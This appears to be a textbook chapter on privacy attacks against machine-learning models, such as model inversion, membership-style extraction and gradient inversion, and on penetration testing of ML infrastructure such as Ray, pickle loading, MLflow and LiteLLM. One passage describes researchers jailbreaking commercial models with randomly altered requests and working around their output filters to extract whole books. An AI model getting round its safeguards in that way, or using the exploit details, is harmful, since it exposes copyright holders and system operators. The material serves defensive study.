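| Attribute inference | One missing value in a known person's record | Most of the rest of the record, and the ability to query the model |
| Training-data extraction | A particular passage or image from the training data | The ability to prompt a generative model, and a copy of the original to confirm the match |
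| Gradient inversion | The examples that someone else is training on | The gradients that person sends out, and the model's current weights |
| Embedding inversion | The text behind a stored vector | The vector, plus access to the model that made it or leaked pairs of texts and vectors |

Class inversion reveals less about any one person when more people share the class. Each class in a face-recognition model is usually one person, so a typical image in the class shows that person's face. Thousands of patients may share the label "urgent" in the hospital's scan model, so inverting that label would at best produce a generic urgent scan.

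### Inferring a patient's genes from a drug dose

The first attack called "model inversion" was a case of attribute inference. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) attacked a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on their genes. The model was a linear regression, trained on the genes, background and doses of 2,644 patients.

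The attacker knows a patient's background and the dose that finally suited them, and wants to know which of three variants of a gene called VKORC1 they have:

1. Complete the patient's record with each variant in turn.
2. Run the model on each version and compare the predicted dose with the real one.
3. Multiply how well the dose fits by how common the variant is, and choose the variant with the highest result.

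Suppose the patient takes 22 milligrams a week, and the model predicts 21, 30 and 40 milligrams for the three variants. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 milligrams, the relative likelihoods of the real dose under the three variants are 0.995, 0.726 and 0.198. If 35%, 35% and 30% of patients have these variants, the probabilities that this patient has each one are about 53%, 38% and 9%. The attacker's chance of guessing the variant correctly rises from 35% to 53%.

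The gain in the real study was similar. The attack was up to 58% accurate, compared with 36% for guesses based only on how common each variant was.

### Reconstructing a face

Trying every possible value works for three gene variants but not for the 10,304 pixels of a small photograph. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), therefore searched for an image with the gradient. Their attack starts from a blank image x and changes its pixels step by step to solve this problem:

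minimise over x: 1 − p_name(x)

Here p_name(x) is the model's confidence that x shows the named person. The calculation is much like that of an evasion attack, but the attacker raises the confidence in a chosen label and is not limited by a perturbation budget.

The researchers trained three models to recognise 40 people from seven photographs each. They showed each reconstruction to paid workers, who had to pick the person out of five photographs or answer that the person was not there. For the simplest model, which had no hidden layers, an attack took 1.4 seconds and 75% of the answers were right, compared with just under 20% for random guessing. Reconstructions from the two more complex networks were blurrier, and workers did worse on them.

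The line-up used photographs of the target that the model had not trained on. The test therefore shows that the model revealed what a person looked like, but not that it returned a training photograph.

An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient from confidence scores, but this took about 20,000 queries per step and would have taken 50 to 80 days for the complex networks. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped the attack from producing a recognisable face. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the rounding, and HopSkipJump, the evasion attack described earlier, estimates a gradient from labels alone.

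### Using a generative model as a prior

On deep networks, attacks of this kind failed to produce convincing images. A search over raw pixels can find a meaningless pattern that the model labels with great confidence, just as an evasion attack can. *The Secret Revealer* (2019) introduced a way to rule out most such patterns. The attacker first trains a generator on public photographs of other people. The generator, G, turns a short list of numbers, w, into a realistic face, and the attacker searches over w instead of pixels:

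minimise over w: −log p_name(G(w)) + λ × (penalty for an unrealistic image)

The first term favours faces that the target model classifies as the named person. The second keeps the search among plausible faces, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The same idea works on medical images. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) applied it to chest X-rays as well as faces, and looked for varied examples of each class instead of a single best one. An attack on the hospital's model could therefore produce convincing scans, but they would be examples of what the model classifies as urgent and need not match any patient.

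### Why a realistic face need not be a leaked one

Most researchers measure attack accuracy. They train a second classifier on the same private photographs and count a reconstruction as a success if this classifier identifies the right person. Realism isn't evidence of a leak, because a generator produces realistic faces even if the target model leaks nothing.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that this measure greatly overstates success. They repeated 27 published set-ups and asked Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. These are some of their results for face recognition:

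| Attack | Private photographs | Public images for the generator | Success by the standard measure | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces (faces in artworks) | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |

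Gemini classified about seven in ten of the declared successes in the first row as not looking like the person. The success rate was higher when the public images came from the same collection as the private ones, so a tester has to state how closely the attacker's public data resembled the private data.

Ho and colleagues explain the false successes as a kind of adversarial example. The attack finds features that cause the target model to identify the person, even though they don't resemble that person. These features transfer to the second classifier because it was trained on the same task with the same photographs. In one check, the second classifier accepted 89.04% of the reconstructions that did not look like the person, but only 0.94% of photographs of strangers.

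When Gemini judged pairs of real photographs, it recognised 93.84% of true matches and wrongly accepted 4.41% of false ones. Errors of that size could not explain a 60-point gap, though reconstructions may be harder to judge than photographs.

*DiffMI* (2025) defends testing reconstructed faces with recognition models that the attacker did not use during the attack. If a reconstruction passes as the victim on several unrelated systems, a criminal could use it to impersonate the victim, even if a human would see little likeness. This is a good argument when a face is used as a password, but it is weaker when the worry is that a stranger could learn what someone looks like.

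The method used to judge reconstructed images can also hide leaks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) points out that a standard classifier may miss facial structure that a person would see, so it scores the same saved images with two different classifiers. Neither score shows how many photographs have leaked. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025) measures this more directly by counting the training images that have at least one close match among the reconstructions.

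### Is the attacker only learning about the population?

The warfarin attack also worked on patients whose records were not in the training data, because the gene affects the right dose for everyone. It was only about 4 percentage points more accurate on training patients. Most of what the attacker inferred therefore came from the general relationship between gene and dose that the model had learned.

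*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) turned this observation into a general objection. Imputation means filling in missing values from statistical patterns, and survey researchers have done it since the 1970s without treating it as a privacy attack. When gender was missing from Texas hospital records, always guessing the more common one was right 62% of the time. Imputation without access to the target model was right 66% of the time, and the best black-box attack, which itself used imputation, was right 68% of the time. Three other attacks did no better than always guessing the more common gender.

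A fair test therefore needs two comparisons. Comparing the attack with imputation from the same background data, without the model, shows what access to the model adds. Comparing the attack's success on training records with its success on similar records outside the training data shows what people risk by contributing their records.

How much the model adds depends on what the attacker already has. Jayaraman and Evans tried to find Hispanic patients in the Texas data and checked the 100 records about which each method was most confident. These are the shares that were right:

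| Records the attacker already has | Imputation | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The attacker gained almost nothing from the model when they had 5,000 similar records, but when they had only 50, access to the weights doubled the share of correct guesses. The white-box attack, which looks for neurons whose activity correlates with the sensitive value, also identified some patients whom imputation missed.

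Even so, the attacks worked about equally well on people outside the training data. Researchers disagree about whether this violates privacy. Many regard learning about a population as ordinary science, but Jayaraman and Evans argue that it becomes a privacy risk when it lets an attacker guess more accurately about an individual.

The objection does not apply to every attack. In their 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys, one of which asked whether people had cheated on a partner. The published trees included the number of training respondents who followed each path. Using these counts, the attack never wrongly labelled someone in the training data as having cheated, but it was much less reliable when it labelled other people as having cheated. This difference is good evidence that the trees revealed something about the respondents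 themselves.

### Recovering inputs from gradients and embeddings

In federated learning, several hospitals can train a model together without pooling their scans. Each hospital computes a gradient on its own scans and sends it to a central server, which combines the gradients and updates the model. The server never receives a scan, but each gradient depends on the scans used to compute it.

An attacker at the server can start with a random image x′ and label y′, compute the gradient they would produce, and adjust both until it matches the gradient g that a hospital sent:

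minimise over x′ and y′: ‖gradient of loss(h_θ(x′), y′) − g‖²

Gradient inversion attacks reconstruct training data from the gradient with respect to the model's weights. According to *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an early attack recovered training data almost perfectly from shallow networks. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews later attacks, which added knowledge of what natural images look like and extended the method to large batches and to text.

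These demonstrations may exaggerate the danger to real image systems. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested modern networks in realistic configurations and concluded that reconstructing images was improbable, even from the gradient of a single image. The conclusion applies to attacks that match gradients by optimisation, carried out by a server that follows the protocol but studies what it receives, and a server that tampers with the model could reconstruct more.

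Embedding inversion is a more practical concern for many organisations. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and companies store embeddings to search documents by meaning. An attacker can train a language model to turn these lists back into text, even though a company might treat them as harmless. This can work even on text that was never in any model's training data.

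Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested text reconstruction on commercial embedding models. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at the ends. The texts were instructions of only 60 to 80 characters, not patient records, so the result does not give a recovery rate for referral letters.

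*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the access that inversion attacks need and finds that all of them require either the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A commercial model is easy to query, so this requirement offers little protection if someone copies the stored embeddings. Adding noise to the embeddings can make inversion harder. Multiplying them all by a secret number does not, because an attacker can undo this by rescaling each embedding to a standard length (*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, 2026).

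### Extracting text that a model has memorised

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 50-token passage has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²⁷ if the model gives each token a probability of 0.3, and about 60% if it gives each one 0.99. A model that has memorised a passage gives it an unusually high probability, and extraction means getting the model to write it out.

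The standard test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token training passage and counts a success if the model's next 50 tokens, about 38 words, match the passage exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) extends the test to near matches, since a passage with one changed comma can reveal as much as an exact copy.

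An attacker without a copy of the training data can generate a lot of text and look for passages the model has probably memorised. Wang and Luan note that this turns extraction into a form of membership inference.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that extraction increases consistently with model size and with how often a passage appears in the training data. It also cites evidence that, among similar languages, models memorise more from those with less training text.

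A match is not always evidence of memorisation, because a good model can guess a predictable phrase. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that every extraction test needs comparable text that the model cannot have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from afterwards:

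| Length of the continuation | Exact matches, training passages | Exact matches, later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent extraction at 10 tokens was therefore good guessing, compared with almost none at 50 tokens. The researchers also repeated a published test in which a program searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a famous quotation. The program found a prompt for a line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also found one for a sentence that a basketball player said long after the model's training had ended.

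For a more sensitive test, Cooper and colleagues calculate each passage's probability directly and set a threshold that few or none of the unseen passages exceed. With N unseen passages, the lowest false-positive rate they can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so a strict test needs many unseen passages.

### Books in deployed models

Most extraction research uses models whose weights are public. Commercial services train their models to refuse certain requests, and they check the output with filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these safeguards prevent extraction. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models. Most of the books were ones that an open model was known to have memorised heavily.

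The researchers gave each model a short excerpt from the start of a book and asked for the rest of the passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that tries randomly altered versions of a request until one works. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking the model to continue without supplying any more of the book.

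The replies were often slightly inexact, so the researchers counted near-verbatim passages with a strict rule. A program found runs of identical words, joined runs separated by at most two words, and discarded results shorter than 20 words. It then joined those separated by at most ten words and kept only passages with at least 100 matching words. The score is the number of matching words in these passages divided by the length of the book. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

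| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of each of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other attempts recovered at most 10% of a book. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the training cutoff of all four models, and none could continue even its opening.

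The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank their safety. Ahmed and colleagues also chose famous books, which probably appear many times on the web, in whole or in quotations, unlike most letters about a single patient. All four companies have since released newer models, and these percentages can't be assumed to apply to them.

### What a failed extraction shows

GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues extracted more text when they started again from the opening of each chapter and retried refused requests after a delay. The first test had missed passages that the model had memorised, so they describe their results as a loose lower bound on memorisation.

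The result of a failed extraction test applies only to the method used and the number of attempts made. If each independent attempt has probability p of producing a passage, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 times to extract a referral letter from the hospital's language model and never succeeds. This shows, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 0.3%. If p were 0.01%, such a test would miss the letter nine times out of ten, but an attacker who made 100,000 attempts would almost certainly obtain it.

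A tester with the weights can calculate p instead of waiting for the passage to appear. Cooper and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and used a more recent book by the same author to set each threshold. They found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would reproduce only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some memorised passages had probabilities near 10⁻²¹, so extracting one at a thousand attempts a second would take about seven times the age of the universe.

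The hospital should therefore ask how much training data an attacker could extract within a realistic number of attempts, which measures the present danger, and how much the model has memorised. The second figure is larger, and matters if someone finds a better extraction method or obtains the weights.

### What the common defences change

Deduplication, which removes repeated passages before training, should reduce extraction because repetition increases it. It does not prevent the extraction of a passage that appears only once but is still memorised. It also has to catch near-copies, which have small differences in wording or punctuation. Cooper and colleagues count a near-copy as part of the training data because the model has seen its content.

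An output filter is meant to block memorised text from appearing in replies, but the text remains in the model. In the book experiments, Gemini's filter sometimes returned an empty reply, and long replies from Claude could trigger refusals. The researchers avoided most of these problems by changing their settings, including the length of each reply. A filter also can't stop someone who has the weights from running the model without it.

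Differential privacy limits both membership inference and extraction of a single record, but the limit weakens if the record has copies. Leaving aside δ, k copies turn the factor e^ε in the definition into e^(kε). With ε = 1, the factor is 2.7 for one copy and about 22,000 for ten, so a hospital that relies on differential privacy still needs to remove duplicate records.

Differential privacy's guarantee does not cover what a model learns from many people at once. *The Secret Revealer* found standard differential privacy "of little avail" against class inversion, and Jayaraman and Evans found that it did not stop attribute inference. In the warfarin study, differential privacy stopped the attack when ε was 1 or less, but the noise made the recommended doses worse. In simulated clinical trials with ε up to 5, patients' risk of death or other serious harm was as much as 1.26 times that under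 ordinary fixed dosing. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting who can use the model when privacy and usefulness conflict this badly.

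## What does a penetration test of machine-learning infrastructure examine?

Restricting who can use a model protects patients only if the hospital's servers enforce the restriction. A penetration tester looks for ways to bypass it, such as through a model registry that doesn't require a password.

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) sets out NIST's method for penetration tests. The guide is older than today's machine-learning software, but its four phases still apply: planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

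### From planning to report

In the planning phase, before any attacks begin, the hospital and the testers agree on goals and rules, and managers give written approval. The agreement must list the machines in scope, because some of the hospital's software may run on a supplier's servers, and the hospital has no right to authorize attacks on those.

It also determines whether the testers start as outsiders, with little more than a list of network addresses, or as insiders, already on the network with some access, usually that of an ordinary employee. If the hospital wants both tests, the outsider test normally comes first.

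In discovery, the testers first find out which machines respond, what services they offer and which software versions they run. They then compare this list with databases of known vulnerabilities. Most publicly known flaws have a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared catalogue, and a severity score out of ten. Automated scanners make the comparison quickly but raise many false alarms. People are slower but can spot new or obscure flaws that a scanner misses.

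In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the weaknesses they have found. A successful attack proves that a weakness is real, which a scanner can only flag as possible. After each success, the testers return to discovery, because the attack may have revealed more of the network or given them more privileges.

Scarfone and colleagues note that most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses. A tester with a radiologist's account might find that the hospital's experiment tracker needs no login. The tracker's settings might contain a password for the data store, and that password might open every patient's scans even though the tracker needs only a few. A tester who reported these three defects separately could rate each one as minor, but together they expose all the scans. The tester can prove this by reading one invented record that the hospital had planted.

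Reporting happens during the other phases. The testers keep logs and update administrators on their progress, and at the end they describe each vulnerability, rate its risk and explain how to reduce it.

The testers use real attacks, which can damage a live system, and even experienced testers cannot remove that risk entirely. A crashed inference server could delay an urgent scan. The hospital could let the testers attack a copy filled with invented patient records instead, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that copies usually differ from the live system, so testers may miss vulnerabilities. For example, if the copy lacked the real cloud passwords, the weakness in the tracker would look harmless.

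### The parts of the hospital's system

| Component | What it does | What a tester tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks | Let data scientists write and run code in a web page | Open one without permission and run commands with its owner's rights |
| Data store | Holds scans and labels | Read scans or change labels from an account that should not be able to |
| Experiment tracker | Records the settings and results of training runs | Read stored passwords, or use the server to reach internal addresses |
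| Model registry | Stores versions of each model | Download a model or replace it with another |
| Job scheduler | Spreads training and other work over many machines | Submit a job without permission |
| Inference server | Loads a model and answers requests | Run commands on it, including through the ports it uses to talk to other machines |
| Gateway | Passes requests to outside companies' language models | Steal or misuse the keys that pay for those models |
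| Containers | Keep programs on the same machine apart | Get from one container into another, or into the machine itself |
| Graphics processors | Do most of the arithmetic | Use them for unrelated work, or read data left behind by someone else's job |

Much machine-learning infrastructure is ordinary computing, and testers look for the same weak passwords and missing patches as anywhere else. But a few weaknesses recur in machine-learning software. Its developers often wrote it for researchers who shared a private network and wanted many machines to exchange large amounts of data quickly. Such software often exists to run code that users send, so a missing login can do more harm than on an ordinary website.

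### Services that assume a trusted network

Ray, an open-source job scheduler, is the best-known example. It accepted jobs over the network without a login, so anyone who could reach a Ray server could run commands on it. The missing login was listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's maintainers disputed that it was a vulnerability because they intended Ray only for a "strictly-controlled network environment".

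Many users ran Ray on the open internet anyway. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe an attack campaign that their company, Oligo Security, reported in March 2024 as the first known to target AI workloads. Attackers compromised thousands of Ray servers, stole passwords and data from running jobs, and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

New attackers exploited the same weakness in 2025. They spread through each cluster with Ray's own scheduling functions and kept processor use to about 60% to avoid detection. On some clusters, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while a hidden miner was using them. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of one A100, a high-end graphics processor, at $3 to $4 an hour. At that price, 30 days of mining on eight rented A100s would cost the hospital about $17,000 to $23,000.

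The researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. They confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys meant to attract attackers. No version of Ray directly fixes CVE-2023-48022, so operators have to keep outsiders away from the cluster themselves.

Attackers can sometimes reach Ray even when it is not exposed to the internet. Another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), visiting a malicious website or seeing a compromised advertisement was enough for a developer's browser to pass the attacker's requests to Ray. Ray had a check meant to reject requests from browsers, but it did not work for Firefox and Safari. OSV's advisory *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) traces the flaw to the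 long-standing decision not to require a login.

Ray's developer, Anyscale, disclosed the flaw in November 2025 along with a fix in version 2.52.0. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting it and gave federal agencies three days to act. According to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, CISA does not publish details of such attacks, so the public does not know what the attackers took.

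Ray 2.52.0 also introduced a secret-token login, but OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) records that it is off by default. Anyscale (2026) advises users to upgrade and turn it on. A tester who checked only version numbers would miss an up-to-date Ray server that still allows access without a login.

Testers should also check where a service can actually be reached, because this can differ from what its configuration file says. vLLM, a popular inference server, relied on a component of PyTorch, the software library that many models run on. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, this component accepted connections on every network interface, whatever address an operator gave it. PyTorch's developers said that this was intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround.

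### Messages that run code

Pickle is a Python format for saving objects, such as a trained model, and loading them later. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python runs when it loads the file. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so whoever made the file can run their own code on the machine that loads it.

Developers like pickle because it saves a complicated object in one line of code. Using it is reasonable when the same person saves and loads the file, but many inference servers also used pickle for messages from other machines.

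Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how this mistake spread. In 2024 Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its language models, unpickled network messages without authenticating the sender. It then found nearly identical code in servers from NVIDIA, Modular and the vLLM and SGLang projects. Developers had copied files from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

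Most of the developers responded, in different ways:

| Software | Date | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain-text data format |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a check that messages come from someone with a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format |
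| SGLang | 2026 | Fixed the flaw in version 0.5.10, after earlier incomplete fixes |

NVIDIA's check blocks anyone without the key, so it protects a server only as long as the key stays secret. CERT/CC, which issued the official warning about Cylance, recorded the SGLang fix and advises developers to avoid pickle altogether. Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project, was still vulnerable when Oligo Security published its account.

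The same weakness has continued to appear in other programs for running language models. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes it in KTransformers. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, LMDeploy had a safety check, but it checked whether a message was of the expected type only after unpickling it. By then, any hostile instructions in the message would already have run.

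LMCache, which speeds up language-model servers by storing intermediate results for reuse, had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-105192. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October 2026 and scored it 9.8 out of 10. An attacker could run commands on the cache server by sending a single message, without logging in. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that no fixed version existed.

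By default, the cache server accepted connections only from its own machine, which protected simple installations. Operators who wanted several machines to share a cache had to open the server to the network. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, opened it on every network interface. In the official container images, the server also ran as root, the account with the most rights, so an intruder would have had those rights.

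The fix arrived nine days after the disclosure. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that version 0.5.6 no longer uses pickle for these messages, its example deployments accept only local connections, and its containers no longer run as root. Neither account mentions any thefts, but JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to tell whether someone had already attacked their server.

### Malicious model files and the limits of scanners

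Stored files pose the same danger as messages. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-68772* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in ZenML, a tool that runs the steps of a machine-learning project in order. An attacker who could write to a shared store could replace a saved file with a malicious pickle. The attacker's commands would then run on the computer of the next person or automated job to load the file.

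If the hospital's registry stores models as pickles, anyone allowed to upload a model can in effect run commands on the inference server. A tester should list every account that can write to the registry, including automated ones, and ask whether the hospital would give each of them control of that server.

One defence is to scan model files before loading them. A scanner reads a pickle's instructions without carrying them out and looks for functions that a model should not need, such as those that start other programs. If the scanner works from a list of forbidden functions, it will miss any dangerous function not on the list. A list of permitted functions is safer but blocks harmless models with unusual parts.

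Attackers have got past such scanners. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported that the pickle scanner on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, had failed to flag two malicious models hosted there. The files were damaged, which disrupted the scan. Python carries out a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so it would have run the malicious ones before reaching the damage.

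A model file that passed a scan when a data scientist uploaded it may have changed by the time the server loads it a month later, as the ZenML flaw shows. The hospital can guard against this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved model and having the server check the file against it before loading.

A better defence is a format that cannot contain instructions. A safetensors file holds only arrays of numbers and a description of their names and shapes, so loading it does not run any code from the file. For older files, PyTorch offers a restricted mode that lets a pickle call only a short list of approved functions. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, which allowed a malicious file to run code despite the restriction, and version 2.6 fixed it. In January 2026 they disclosed another flaw in the restricted mode, CVE-2026-24747, which let a malicious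 file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code, and version 2.10.0 fixed it.

A safer format also has to be used consistently. Before the fix, LMCache already sent its messages in MessagePack, but it allowed one kind to carry a pickle. Some models come with separate Python files, which loading software will run if the user agrees, whatever format the weights are in.

Scanning a model file or storing it in a safer format does not test how the model behaves. If a contractor had planted a backdoor in the hospital's scan-sorting model through mislabelled training scans, the model would still pass every file scanner and load safely from a safetensors file.

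### Making a server fetch internal addresses

Many servers fetch content from web addresses for users. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gives such a server an address that only machines on the internal network can reach, and the server fetches the content there.

The most valuable of these addresses in a cloud data centre is often that of the metadata service, which gives each machine temporary credentials for storage and other services. The service normally answers requests from the machine itself, so it may return credentials even when an attacker has caused the machine to make the request.

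Attackers used this method in 2026 against MLflow, an experiment tracker and model registry with more than 60 million downloads a month. When a model changes, MLflow can notify other programs by sending a message to a web address, and it has a function to test whether the address works. In the default installation, anyone could use that function without logging in and see the reply.

MLflow's developers had added a protection against forged requests in an earlier version. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), it failed because the software checked the address a user entered but not any address it was then redirected to.

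SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that attacks began within hours of the MLflow flaw receiving its CVE number. According to WatchTowr, a company that monitors exposed systems, the attackers took cloud credentials and other secrets. MLflow 3.15.0 fixes the flaw, and CISA told federal agencies to install it within two weeks.

The harm to a hospital would depend on what the stolen credentials allowed. If they let the tracker write only to its own folder, an attacker could corrupt some records of past experiments. If an engineer had saved time by giving the tracker access to all the hospital's storage, the attacker could copy every scan. A tester who obtains such credentials therefore has to find out what they give access to.

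Installing the fix does not cancel credentials that an attacker has already copied, so WatchTowr also advises operators to search their logs for signs of intrusion and check which credentials were exposed.

### Gateways that hold everyone's keys

If the hospital adds language models from several companies, its engineers may send all requests through a gateway such as LiteLLM. The gateway lets them control spending and change suppliers easily, but it also puts the API keys for every supplier in one place.

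Microsoft (2026) investigated an intrusion into an exposed LiteLLM gateway and found evidence consistent with attackers combining two flaws. The first, CVE-2026-42271, let a logged-in user run commands on the server. The second, CVE-2026-48710, was in software that LiteLLM relies on and could let an attacker skip the login. A tester who assessed only the first flaw might have concluded that only trusted staff could exploit it.

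The intruders copied the suppliers' keys, the gateway's master key and the password to its database. They used the password to copy more records, including keys the gateway had issued to its users. They also prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining and left a way to get back in.

Microsoft advises operators to keep LiteLLM patched and replace any keys that an intruder may have seen. To limit the harm from the next flaw, it also recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit, keeping the suppliers' keys in a separate secret store, and restricting the gateway's database account to the records it needs. A penetration tester can check all three measures by starting from an assumed break-in and counting the keys an intruder could reach.

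Replacing stolen keys can fail if the intruder is still present. In another case Microsoft investigated, attackers broke into RAGFlow, which finds documents for a language model to use in its answers. They altered the program to send them every supplier key an administrator entered. An administrator who replaced a stolen key without finding the alteration would have given them the new one.

SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026) describes how attackers also published two malicious releases of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index, from which most Python programmers install software. The releases stole credentials from the computers that installed them. A network scan would not have revealed a problem on a server with either release installed, so a tester also needs a list of the packages and versions the hospital has installed.

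Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reported two more flaws on 15 October, CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823. A gateway that was safe from the attacks in Microsoft's report might still have been vulnerable to these.

Attackers are looking for such servers. On 12 June the security company Darktrace noticed a LiteLLM server connected to Amazon's AI service contacting cryptocurrency-mining systems, according to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz ran honeypots for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and several other AI services.

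Honeypots record attempts and cannot show how many real organisations attackers have broken into. Even so, the honeypot records, Microsoft's cases and CISA's warnings together are much stronger evidence of criminal activity than researchers have for gradient attacks or membership inference. The intruders in Microsoft's cases wanted keys, continued access and computing power, and Microsoft does not report that they tampered with any model.

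### Separating containers and tenants

Containers on the same machine share its operating system, so the separation between them depends on settings. Microsoft found an example in an attack on Kestra, a scheduler for automated tasks. The attackers probably bypassed the login through a flaw called CVE-2026-49869, then created a task that ran their commands, as Kestra tasks are designed to do.

Kestra was running in a container, which should have confined the attackers to that one program. But the container had access to the control interface of Docker, the software that managed all the containers on the machine. The attackers used this access to read the settings of neighbouring containers, where engineers often keep passwords, and they installed a cryptocurrency miner. Testers look for this kind of access because it can let an attacker who breaks into one program take over the whole machine.

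Separation matters even more when several tenants, such as different hospitals, share a language-model server. The server may cache the results of processing one tenant's text to avoid repeating the work. The day before JFrog disclosed the flaw in LMCache, a GitHub user alleged that outsiders could read different tenants' cached data without logging in. The Hacker News stressed that the claims came from a single account and that LMCache's maintainers had not confirmed them.

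A tester can check for such a leak safely by storing an invented patient's letter as one tenant, then trying to retrieve it as another. Even if the tester cannot retrieve it directly, the system may still leak information through side channels, such as differences in response time that reveal whether someone else has sent the same text.

One tenant can also cut off service to the others. Before version 0.30.0, released on 22 September, a malformed request could crash a vLLM server that used LMCache's shared mode. The flaw did not let anyone run code or read data, and its severity score was only 6.5. A crash could still be serious for a hospital that relied on the server to summarise urgent letters, so a tester has to judge severity by the system's use as well as the published score.

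### AI agents that search for flaws

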